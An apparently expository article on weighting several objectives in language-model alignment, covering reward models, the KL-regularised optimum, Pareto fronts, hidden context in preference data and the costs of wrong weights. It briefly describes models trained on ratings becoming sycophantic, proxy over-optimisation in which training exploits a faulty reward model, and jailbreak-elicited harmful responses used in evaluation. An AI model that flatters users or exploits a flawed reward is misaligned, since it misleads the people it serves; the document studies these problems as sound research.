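# Weighting multiple objectives in language-model alignment when the right weights are unknown

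## Objectives, rewards and the weight vector

A language model first learns to predict text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Alignment then adjusts the model to bring its answers closer to what people want. Multi-objective alignment does this for several goals at once, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. The usual method scores each answer separately on each goal, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The model then learns to write answers with a high total. Someone has to choose the weights, usually without knowing which ones are right.

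The choice matters because the goals conflict. The most complete answer to a risky question is often the most dangerous one, while a refusal is safe but not very useful. An objective (some papers write "attribute") is a quality that a developer aims for, and a reward is the number that a response gets on one objective.

### From people's choices to a reward

Some rewards need only a fixed rule, such as counting tokens to measure brevity. No such rule exists for helpfulness, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to calculate the reward. The reward model is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: training a model that can follow instructions, collecting people's preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the first model against the reward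 model.

The preferences come in pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The most common kind of reward model turns these picks into numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which assumes that every response y has a hidden score r(y) and that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))).

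Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a whole response. Its training loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the annotator's choice, so training pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's. Lambert points out that only differences in score matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A reward of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, which matters when adding it to a reward from another source.

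With several objectives, the developer trains a separate reward model for each. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes data in which every pair of responses has a separate label for each objective, so one response can be preferred for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The reward models then give each response a list of scores, one per objective.

A developer can use these scores in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes responses to many prompts, the reward models score them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the responses that scored well. Guided decoding leaves the model unchanged and steers it while it writes. Because reward models score finished responses, guided decoding needs another way to evaluate partial ones. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) uses a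 value function for each objective, which predicts the final reward from a partial response, assuming the unaltered model writes the rest. The model generates K possible continuations, each a block of B tokens, and the value functions score them. The continuation with the highest weighted value is added to the text, and the process repeats. If a block is as long as a whole response, the method reduces to writing K responses and keeping the best. Single-token blocks require more compute because the value functions have to run at every token.

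### The weighted sum

For a prompt x and a response y, the total is

R(x, y) = w₁·r₁(x, y) + w₂·r₂(x, y) + … + wₙ·rₙ(x, y).

The list w = (w₁, …, wₙ) is the weight vector. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) state the usual condition that no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. For two objectives it is a line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and for three it is a triangle. At each corner, a single objective has all the weight. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 doesn't change the ranking of responses, because it multiplies every total by the same positive number. With n objectives, choosing n − 1 weights determines the last one.

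A weight vector sets how much a gain on one objective counts against a loss on another. With weights of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness, one point of helpfulness is worth three points of harmlessness, but the size of a point depends on each reward model's scale. The weights are therefore not the same as importance in the ordinary sense. Kim and colleagues warn that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may find that a model with exactly these weights doesn't behave as they expected.

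Papers call this sum linear scalarisation, and *Preference Orchestrator* describes it as the typical approach. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) observes that most studies reduce the rewards to a single number, and lists alternatives to a fixed weighted sum, including weights that change during training and Tchebycheff scalarisation. In its basic form, Tchebycheff scalarisation judges a result by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, so a high score on one objective can't make up for a large shortfall on another.

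### Three responses and the Pareto front

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to open a lock without the key. Response A gives full instructions, B explains how the lock works and recommends a locksmith, and C is little more than a refusal. The scores below are invented. The last three columns give the weighted sum at three weight vectors, each written with the weight on helpfulness first.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | w = (0.6, 0.4) | w = (0.5, 0.5) | w = (0.4, 0.6) |
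|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Some options can be compared without any weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines one option as *Pareto-dominating* another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. An option is Pareto-optimal if nothing dominates it, so no available alternative improves on it for one objective without being worse on another. The Pareto-optimal options form the Pareto front.

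Response A scores highest on helpfulness and lowest on harmlessness, C does the reverse, and B falls between them on both. None of the three dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. B would dominate a fourth response with scores of (0.4, 0.4), so a developer could discard that response whatever the weights. But choosing among A, B and C requires information beyond the scores.

A weighted sum chooses among the three responses by giving helpfulness a weight of w and harmlessness a weight of 1 − w, then selecting the highest total. A totals 0.2 + 0.7w, C totals 0.9 − 0.7w, and B totals 0.5 at every w. A and C tie at 0.55 when w = 0.5. The sum selects A above that point and C below it, so moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 replaces a near-refusal with full instructions. A small error in the weights can therefore have a large effect. The sum never selects B, an instance of the known weakness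 that *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) cites against fixed linear weights.

When the options are whole models rather than single responses, a model's score on an objective is an average over everything it writes, which can mislead. A model that returns A half the time and C half the time averages 0.55 on both objectives. This is higher than the scores of a model that always returns B, although no user of the first model ever gets a balanced answer. Nobody can also list all possible models and check which ones dominate. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) note in *Rewarded soups* that the true front is unknown in real applications, because better data or a better algorithm might improve every reward at once. A Pareto front reported for language models is the front that a particular training procedure could reach.

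### Holding the model near its starting point

Maximising R alone is risky because a reward model is an approximation, fitted to a limited set of comparisons. If training pushes hard enough towards high scores, the language model starts producing kinds of response that no annotator judged, and the score can keep rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. This problem, called proxy over-optimisation, is Lambert's main reason for restraining the optimiser.

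Forgetting is another reason. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) in which models lost more of their earlier skills the further fine-tuning moved them from their starting point. The relationship was strong (R² = 0.96), even though the researchers measured the movement only on data from the new task.

The standard restraint is a penalty for distance from the reference model, which is the model before alignment. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for a response to the reference model's, averaged over responses the new model writes. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the reference model gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, a new model that always answers A has a KL divergence of log 3, or about 1.1.

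Write π for the new model and π₀ for the reference model. Alignment looks for the π that will

maximise λ · Σ wᵢ·rᵢ − KL(π ‖ π₀),

with the rewards averaged over prompts and over the responses that π writes. The number λ is the optimisation strength, and sets how heavily reward counts against staying close. Many papers put a coefficient β on the penalty instead, and then λ = 1/β. To see the trade, put all the weight on helpfulness. The reference model averages 0.53 and a model that always answers A gets 0.9, a gain of 0.37 for a penalty of 1.1. Always answering A therefore beats standing still only once λ exceeds about 3.

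The best π usually lies between those two extremes, and there is an exact formula for it, which Lambert derives for a single reward. The same steps work for a weighted sum:

1. Written out, the objective is the average of λR − log(π/π₀) over π's own responses. Moving λR inside the logarithm turns this into minus the average of log(π / (π₀·exp(λR))).
2. The quantity π₀·exp(λR) would be a probability distribution over responses, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Divide it by its total, Z, and it does. Call the result π*.
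3. For each prompt, the objective is now log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum is at π = π*.

The solution is therefore

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(λ · Σ wᵢ·rᵢ(x, y)) / Z(x).

Each response's probability is its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its weighted reward, divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. A response with zero probability under the reference model therefore keeps zero probability, whatever its rewards. Adding a constant to one of the rewards multiplies every response's factor by the same amount, which cancels in the division by Z, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward doesn't affect the result. The scale of a reward does matter, because doubling a reward has the same effect as doubling its weight.

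At equal weights, the formula gives the three responses these probabilities:

| Optimisation strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 33.9% | 32.2% | 33.9% |
| λ = 10 | 38.4% | 23.3% | 38.4% |
| λ = 100 | 49.8% | 0.3% | 49.8% |

A low λ keeps the model close to the reference model, and a high λ reduces B's probability to almost zero. λ also determines how much a change in weights affects the model, so a weight vector reported without λ gives little information about how the model will behave. The ratio of A's probability to C's is exp(0.7 · λ · (w₁ − w₂)). Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) therefore makes A about four times as likely as C when λ = 10, but only 1.15 times as likely when λ = 1.

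Real systems only approximate π*. Kim and colleagues say that fine-tuning generally can't reach the exact optimum, and they compare their results with the best the available procedure achieves. Son and colleagues obtain the same formula for the next block of text, with value functions in place of rewards, and approximate it by choosing among the K sampled blocks.

### Where the formulation comes from

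The weighted sum and the Pareto front are both much older than language models. Researchers in sequential decision-making (robots, traffic control, water supply) had to settle whether they needed several objectives at all. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, maximising one accumulated number can express any goal, so separate objectives can be converted into a single reward. Roijers and colleagues reply that the conversion requires a rule for combining the objectives, along with weights for that rule, and that these may not be available when the planning or training has to happen.

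Roijers and colleagues distinguish three scenarios, two of which they illustrate with a public transport system that should reduce both travel time and pollution. In the *unknown weights* scenario, both goals convert into money, but the price of pollution credits changes daily and a new plan takes too long to compute. The planner therefore prepares a set of plans that includes a best one for every possible price, and picks from it once the day's price is known. In the *decision support* scenario, the weights are never made explicit. For example, a new train line might spoil a beautiful view, or the decision might belong to a committee whose members want different things. People instead choose from the finished plans, which Roijers and colleagues think is often much easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs beforehand. In the *known weights* scenario, a weighted sum turns the problem into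 an ordinary single-objective one, and difficulties remain only if the rule for combining the objectives is non-linear. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) later added three more scenarios, including one in which the system learns the user's preferences while it is still learning about its environment.

Peter Vamplew, a co-author of the survey, applied the argument to AI alignment with Dazeley and colleagues in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018). They examined ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks for constraining AI and found that all of them require decisions to take several potentially conflicting factors into account. They argued that maximising a single expected utility gives too little support for such decisions, and proposed keeping the utilities as a vector and choosing actions by a non-linear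 rule rather than a weighted sum. Rame and colleagues quote the paper's title in their case for training several models instead of one, but their baseline, which they call standard, uses the linear sum. It trains one model for each of many weight vectors and leaves the choice among them until the user's preference is known. Users of language models may never express that preference as numbers. Son and colleagues call the weights a key component of correct alignment, but note that they are often unknown in practice.

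## Why the right weights are usually unknown

A developer may not know the right weights for several reasons. Nobody may have recorded how annotators traded one objective against another. Users may want different trade-offs, or the same user may want different ones for different prompts. The model may meet prompts that the developer never tested. People may also disagree about what is right even when they all have the facts. These problems need different remedies. For example, better records of annotators' reasons would help with the first problem but not the last.

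### Annotators' trade-offs are hidden in their choices

Most preference datasets record one overall choice per pair of responses, but not how the annotator weighed the objectives behind it. An annotator who picks a short, accurate answer over a long, friendly one may care about brevity, about accuracy, or about avoiding chattiness.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates what judges perceive in two responses from how much each difference matters to them. Seven people compared responses overall and on single attributes, such as clarity or detail. On 21 cases chosen because language models disagreed about them, pairs of raters agreed on the attributes 92.8% of the time but on the better response only 57.6% of the time. They mostly saw the same differences but weighed them differently. A much larger test with language models as judges gave a similar result. For example, all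 19 judges in the main analysis found one home-workout answer more specific than another, but they split 8 to 11 on which was better. The pattern is weaker for some important attributes. Judges who chose different winners agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, so part of their disagreement was about facts rather than weights.

Asking people for their weights is of limited use. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links 1,500 people's stated preferences to their ratings of model responses, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the two. Before talking to any model, participants had rated the importance of several attributes from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7 and fluency 86.8, which reveals little about how people would trade one attribute against another. Chen and colleagues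 therefore looked at each person's relative priorities. People who gave an attribute high priority favoured models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on a text measure of it. A developer's reward is often closer to a text measure than to other people's perceptions. Concrete requests were more informative, as participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

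Developers also can't learn how people weigh a quality from their choices between responses that don't differ on it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional rather than secular values. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

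### How a reward model fills the gap

A developer can fit a single reward model to overall choices anyway, and the fitting will then settle the hidden trade-offs by a rule that nobody picked. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the rule is. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which objective she had in mind. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, which comes from a well-known voting rule. The Borda count of a response a is its average chance of winning a comparison:

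BC(a) = (1/N) · Σ_b P(a over b).

Here N is the number of possible responses, and P(a over b) is the share of choices between a and b that favour a, pooled across all hidden contexts. A comparison of a with itself counts as ½.

Two steps show why the rule appears:

1. At the minimum of the training loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. This happens when every response's predicted wins equal its actual wins: Σ_b 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = N · BC(a).
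2. The left side rises with r(a). A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

If one response always beats another, a small penalty on large scores keeps the scores finite without changing their order. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score, so it only approximately describes a real reward model.

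A chatbot that advises students on college admissions illustrates what the rule can do. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this case without numbers. Most of the chatbot's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users come from high-income families and that each response benefits the two groups as follows. The numbers are invented.

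| Response | Benefit, high income | Benefit, low income | Average benefit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 60 | 10 | 50.0 | 0.77 |
| General encouragement | 58 | 5 | 47.4 | 0.43 |
| Pell Grant information | 55 | 100 | 64.0 | 0.30 |

Every student prefers the response that benefits them most. Essay tips beat encouragement in all comparisons and beat the grant information in 80% of them, so their Borda count is (0.5 + 1 + 0.8)/3, or 0.77. The grant information wins only 20% of its comparisons with each of the others, so the reward model ranks it last, below general encouragement, which is no student's first choice. Yet the grant information would leave the majority at most 5 points worse off than either alternative would, and the minority at least 90 points better off.

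A choice records which response a student prefers, but not by how much. If the grant information were worth 12 points to low-income students instead of 100, they would make the same choices, but its average benefit would be 46.4, the lowest of the three. The same choices are therefore compatible with the grant information being the best response or the worst. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't always recover the ranking by average benefit.

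The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. The two rankings differ when disagreement is concentrated on particular responses, as it is on the grant information. Muting strong preferences can be an advantage because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, a model that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

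Hidden context can also be the objective itself. In HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then used these models to score pairs of responses, each with a safe response and a harmful one that a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) was meant to produce.

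| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model traded off the two objectives in a way no one had chosen. When the data are labeled by objective, developers can simply train separate reward models and combine them explicitly. When the labels are missing, developers can at least detect the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that estimate a range of scores for each response, then calculated how much of the variation in scores the response explains. In one version of the method, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined.

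### People want different trade-offs

Even complete records would not produce a single right weight vector if people want different things. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) says that annotators given identical instructions disagree partly because some value safety more and others value helpfulness more.

The largest survey here covers values rather than objectives such as helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India 20 everyday prompts each, with four responses per prompt. The responses varied along two dimensions, traditional versus secular values and individual autonomy versus security. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of these values. The 21 language models, answering in English, almost always fell into the same combination,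 and their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

People can disagree just as sharply about style. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed a dataset collected by Zhang and colleagues and found a strong average preference for bulleted lists over paragraphs, but estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Annotators varied about twice as much on this feature as on any other in the analysis, which suggests that a developer could handle much of the disagreement by adapting to users on a few features.

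Two early studies of US opinion polls suggest that age, sex, income and similar facts don't predict what people want well enough for a developer to choose weights for each group. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, found only moderate agreement between people with identical demographic profiles, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they had a GPT-3 model predict individuals' answers to multiple-choice questions, it was right 43% of the time with no information about the person, 47% with demographics and political ideology, and 54% when it also had the person's eight most relevant past opinions. Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, grouped more than 18,000 respondents by their opinions and found that every group mixed people from different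 demographic categories. Steering a model with these opinion-based profiles improved on the best baselines by 57% to 77%.

Demographic information helped a little more in a later study, *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025). It raised accuracy from about 50% to 57.5% on political beliefs and to 63.1% on religious ones, roughly as much as a person's other beliefs did. On miscellaneous topics, it raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. All three studies concern opinions on public issues, which are only indirect evidence of how someone would trade brevity against detail. The studies give developers little reason to assign weights by demographic group.

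Some evidence also suggests that individual differences matter less than one might expect. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk to four models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred a model fine-tuned on their own earlier ratings to a generic model, but they preferred it only slightly to one fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. When Chen and colleagues predicted held-out choices in the PRISM data, personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the pooled data improved it by 1.11 points.

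Chen and colleagues found stable differences between participants' preferences, especially about length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate them well. The PRISM models also had instructions to keep responses under 50 words, so participants had little chance to show preferences about length. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods could not learn the main differences in values from PRISM because its responses were too alike. The small gains are a reasonable estimate of what a developer can achieve with data of this kind, but not of how much people differ.

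### The trade-off changes with the prompt

The same person may want a joke to be short and an answer about drug doses to be complete. So the unknown is strictly a function w(x) that gives a weight vector for each prompt x. If brevity deserves a weight of 0.5 for jokes and 0.1 for medical questions, a single weight of 0.3 is wrong for both.

The same trait can help a response in one preference dataset and hurt it in another. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where visitors vote between models, but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Cao and colleagues found that wordier responses tended to win in the public dataset Nectar and lose in PPE Best-of-K, which is also public. These datasets differ in both their judges and their prompts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the prompts.

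In the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on this data could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability in general, even in answers to questions where it matters.

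### Deployment differs from validation

Developers often choose weights by trying several vectors on a validation set, a collection of prompts kept out of training. Son and colleagues object that the result is vulnerable to distribution shift, because the prompts in use may differ from those in the set. Such a shift can change the average of the right weights even if nobody's preferences change. In the example above, if nine tenths of the validation prompts ask for jokes, the average of the right weights on brevity is 0.46. If half of the real users have medical questions, it is 0.30.

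Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, notes that the goals can also change, through changes in regulation, revised safety policies or shifting priorities within an organisation. A larger validation set from the same source would not help with these changes, so the developer needs fresh data from real use or a way to change the weights after training.

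### Some trade-offs are questions of value

Even if a developer knew what every user wants for every prompt, the weights could still be in dispute. In the earlier example about opening a lock, the three answers were full instructions (A), an explanation with a locksmith recommended (B) and a near-refusal (C). Suppose 60% of users rank them A, B, C, and 40%, who worry about burglars, rank them B, C, A. Majority voting selects A, which beats each alternative by 60 to 40. The Borda count selects B, which scores 0.63 against 0.57 for A and 0.30 for C. Surveying more users would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which rule is fair.

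Developers can't avoid the question by leaving it to the training algorithm. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective for learning from preferences implies some rule for collective decisions. Averaging benefits, as in the Pell Grant table, is also such a rule. It counts a point of benefit to a rich student the same as a point to a poor one, which someone who prioritizes the worst-off would reject.

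It is also debatable how far developers should follow people's choices. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and Movva and colleagues found that voters often chose unsafe content over a correct refusal. Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning on people's ratings made models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded both traits in short conversations, but the researchers worry about the long-term effects. Collecting more votes would measure these preferences more accurately, but developers would still have to decide whether to satisfy them.

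### Weights as policy

Some would say that a developer can choose the weights instead of discovering them, so it makes little sense to call them unknown. A company that makes a homework assistant for children, for example, can decide that safety comes before completeness, announce the decision and take responsibility for it. Movva and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they overruled a trade-off they could see in people's votes. They reversed the votes in up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons where people had most clearly favoured harmful content over a refusal, and trained a reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

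This view has much in its favour, because someone has to settle questions of value, and a decision made openly is easier to criticise than one hidden in a training loss. The people who write the policy can also use annotators' implicit trade-offs and disagreements as evidence, without having to estimate a single true answer from them. But the policy still has to cover different kinds of prompt, and users may dispute the company's right to decide for them.

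Even when a policy is undisputed, the right weights are still unknown. Policies describe behaviour in words, while training needs weights, and translating one into the other is unreliable even in much simpler systems. Gans considers a classifier that estimates the probability of some event. If missing the event does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the right rule is to act whenever the probability is at least 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. In theory, a developer can build in this rule by weighting errors on real events four times as heavily during training and acting when the output reaches 0.5. But training normally also includes complexity penalties, which don't scale with the weights. Gans calls the resulting link between these harms and the classifier's behaviour "unstable and model-dependent". Language models add further complications, including rewards on arbitrary scales and the penalty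 for moving away from the reference model.

Writing the policy into a prompt doesn't fix the weights either. Cao and colleagues gave language-model judges a list of the six attributes that mattered most in the choices they were supposed to match. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, then matched more of the choices, but the weights that best described its decisions moved further from the target.

Sometimes no right weights exist. If the policy calls for B, the middle answer about the lock, no choice of weights will make the weighted sum select it.

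## How a wrong weighting over-optimises some goals and neglects others

A developer who doesn't know the right weights still has to train with some. If the weights favour one objective too much, training pushes that objective further than the people the model serves would want, and the model does worse on the others. Researchers call this over-optimisation, but they also use the word for a separate problem, in which a reward stops measuring the quality it stands for.

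*Over-optimising an objective* can happen even when every reward is accurate. An assistant trained with too much weight on helpfulness may give full lock-picking instructions to anyone who asks. The instructions are helpful, but the developer has sacrificed too much harmlessness to get them. *Proxy over-optimisation*, described earlier, is training too hard on an imperfect reward model, and it can happen even when the weights are right. Fixing the weights won't fix the reward model, or vice versa. But a wrong weight can cause proxy over-optimisation by making training push harder on the favoured reward.

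### The three responses under wrong weights

In the lock example, the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness were (0.9, 0.2) for full instructions (A), (0.5, 0.5) for the middle answer (B) and (0.2, 0.9) for a near-refusal (C). The reference model gave each answer a probability of one third. These numbers determine the trained model's average scores for any weights and any λ.

With weights of (0.6, 0.4) and λ = 10, the weighted sums for A, B and C are 0.62, 0.50 and 0.48. Multiplying them by 10 and taking exponentials gives about 493, 148 and 122, so the model answers A 65% of the time, B 19% and C 16%. Its average helpfulness is 0.71 and its average harmlessness is 0.37. The table repeats the calculation for other settings. The last column is the score from someone whose own weights are (0.3, 0.7), such as a landlord worried about burglary.

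| Training weights | λ | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Score at (0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 10 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 10 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 50 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 10 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Training at (0.7, 0.3) makes the model worse for the landlord, lowering its score from the reference model's 0.53 to 0.44. The developer would see an improvement, because the score at the training weights rises from 0.53 to 0.65. The landlord's weights are extreme, but a much smaller disagreement is enough to do harm. The reference model would be better for anyone who gives helpfulness a weight below about 0.48.

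Stronger optimisation makes the same weighting error more harmful. At (0.6, 0.4), raising λ from 10 to 50 moves the average scores from (0.71, 0.37) to (0.90, 0.20), and the model almost always answers A. If the weight on helpfulness is too high by δ, the weight on harmlessness is too low by δ, and the ratio of A's probability to C's, exp(0.7 · λ · (w₁ − w₂)), is too high by a factor of exp(1.4 · λ · δ). An error of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 4 when λ = 10 and by about 1,100 when λ = 50. An error of 0.02 at λ = 50 distorts the ratio as much as an error of 0.1 at λ = 10, so developers who optimise harder need to know the weights more precisely. With λ = 1, even training at (0.7, 0.3) would lower the landlord's score only slightly, to 0.52.

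A single total can hide the change. Someone who weights the two objectives equally would score the models trained at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.3) both at 0.54, although the second model gives out full instructions more than twice as often.

### How a wrong weight exposes a faulty reward

So far the rewards have been accurate. Gans models a faulty reward as a mixture,

r = α·q + (1 − α)·s,

where q is the true quality, s is a spurious feature that people happened to reward in the preference data, and α measures how well the reward tracks the truth. When the reward is part of a weighted sum, the spurious feature enters the trained model's exponent multiplied by λ · w · (1 − α). Raising an objective's weight therefore increases the pressure on the reward model's errors as well as on the quality itself.

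Suppose a fourth response, D, lists dozens of ways to force a lock, most of which don't work. The annotators liked long lists, so the reward model gives D a helpfulness reward of 1.0, although its true helpfulness is 0.1. Its harmlessness is 0.1. The reference model gives D a probability of 1% and each of the other three responses 33%. With λ = 50, the results are as follows.

| Training weights | Share of D | Measured helpfulness | True helpfulness |
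|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 18% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 62% | 0.96 | 0.40 |

Moving the weights from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.1) raises measured helpfulness slightly and cuts true helpfulness almost in half. At equal weights, D's low harmlessness cancelled out its inflated helpfulness score, so the reward model's mistake did little damage. With the larger weight on helpfulness, D's low harmlessness no longer cancelled out the error.

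The effect of a wrong weighting depends on which reward is faulty. Extra weight on a reliable reward, such as a token count for brevity, may reduce over-optimisation of the other proxy rewards. A developer can also limit the damage by constraining a reward so that training does not push it beyond its useful range.

### The capability tax

Gans proves a general version of the landlord's problem, which he calls a "capability tax across criteria". He considers a single prompt with a finite set of possible responses and accurate rewards for each criterion. The developer trains with weights w, but the people using the model have different weights w′. One response, z, is the only best one under w, and a different response, z′, is the only best one under w′. If the optimisation is strong enough, the trained model's average reward under w′ is strictly lower than the reward of z′, which a system that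 waited to learn w′ could have returned. (Gans writes λ for the penalty on leaving the reference model, so his small λ is a large λ here.)

The proof depends on how fast the other responses disappear. For any response y other than z, the formula for the trained model gives

π(y) / π(z) = [π₀(y) / π₀(z)] · exp(−λ · g),

where g is the amount by which y trails z under the training weights. Since g is positive, the ratio goes to zero as λ grows. The model ends up returning z almost every time, and its reward under w′ approaches the reward that w′ gives to z. In the example, training at (0.7, 0.3) makes the model converge on A. The landlord values A at 0.41 and C at 0.69, so the tax approaches 0.28.

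In the limit, the wrong weights cause no loss if they favour the same response as the right ones. A developer who trains at (0.9, 0.1) for people whose weights are (0.6, 0.4) has made a large error, but response A is best under both. The size of an error in the weights is therefore a poor guide to the loss it causes, which depends on whether the error changes which response ranks first.

Training can improve a model even when the capability tax is positive. Gans compares the trained model with an ideal selector that considers every response and knows the right weights, and even the reference model falls short of that standard. For someone with weights of (0.49, 0.51), A is worth 0.543, C is worth 0.557 and the reference model averages 0.533, so a model that always answers A is slightly worse than the best available but better than the reference model. A real selector may also do worse than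 the ideal one, because it can choose only from the responses it has time to generate. Gans accepts that fixing the preferences during training can be better when sampling many responses is too slow or expensive. In that case, he recommends a heavier penalty for moving away from the reference model, which limits both the capability tax and the damage from faulty rewards.

### Objectives with no weight at all

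The most extreme error is to give an objective a weight of zero. Developers seldom do this on purpose, but leaving out a goal that they can't measure or haven't thought of has the same effect. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission is bound to be harmful.

Their model describes an agent changing the state of the world, rather than a language model choosing words. The state has L attributes, each with a minimum value, and a person's utility rises continuously with each attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute requires less of another. The agent's reward rises with some of the attributes but does not depend on at least one, and the agent optimises until the reward approaches its highest possible value.

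Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the state settles, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute and get a higher reward, so the state would not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the gains elsewhere might be worth it. A stronger theorem gives the conditions under which they aren't. Pick any level of utility u, however low. Optimisation will eventually push utility to u or below if two conditions hold. The feasible states with utility of at least u must form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The minimum of an omitted attribute must also be low enough. The proof has three steps:

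1. Because the set is closed and bounded, one of the states with utility of at least u has the highest reward. Call it s*.
2. Starting from s*, lower an omitted attribute and spend the freed resources on a rewarded one. The new state is feasible if the omitted attribute had room to fall, and its reward is higher.
3. The agent will therefore eventually exceed the reward of s*. Any state that does so has utility below u, because s* had the highest reward of all the states at or above u.

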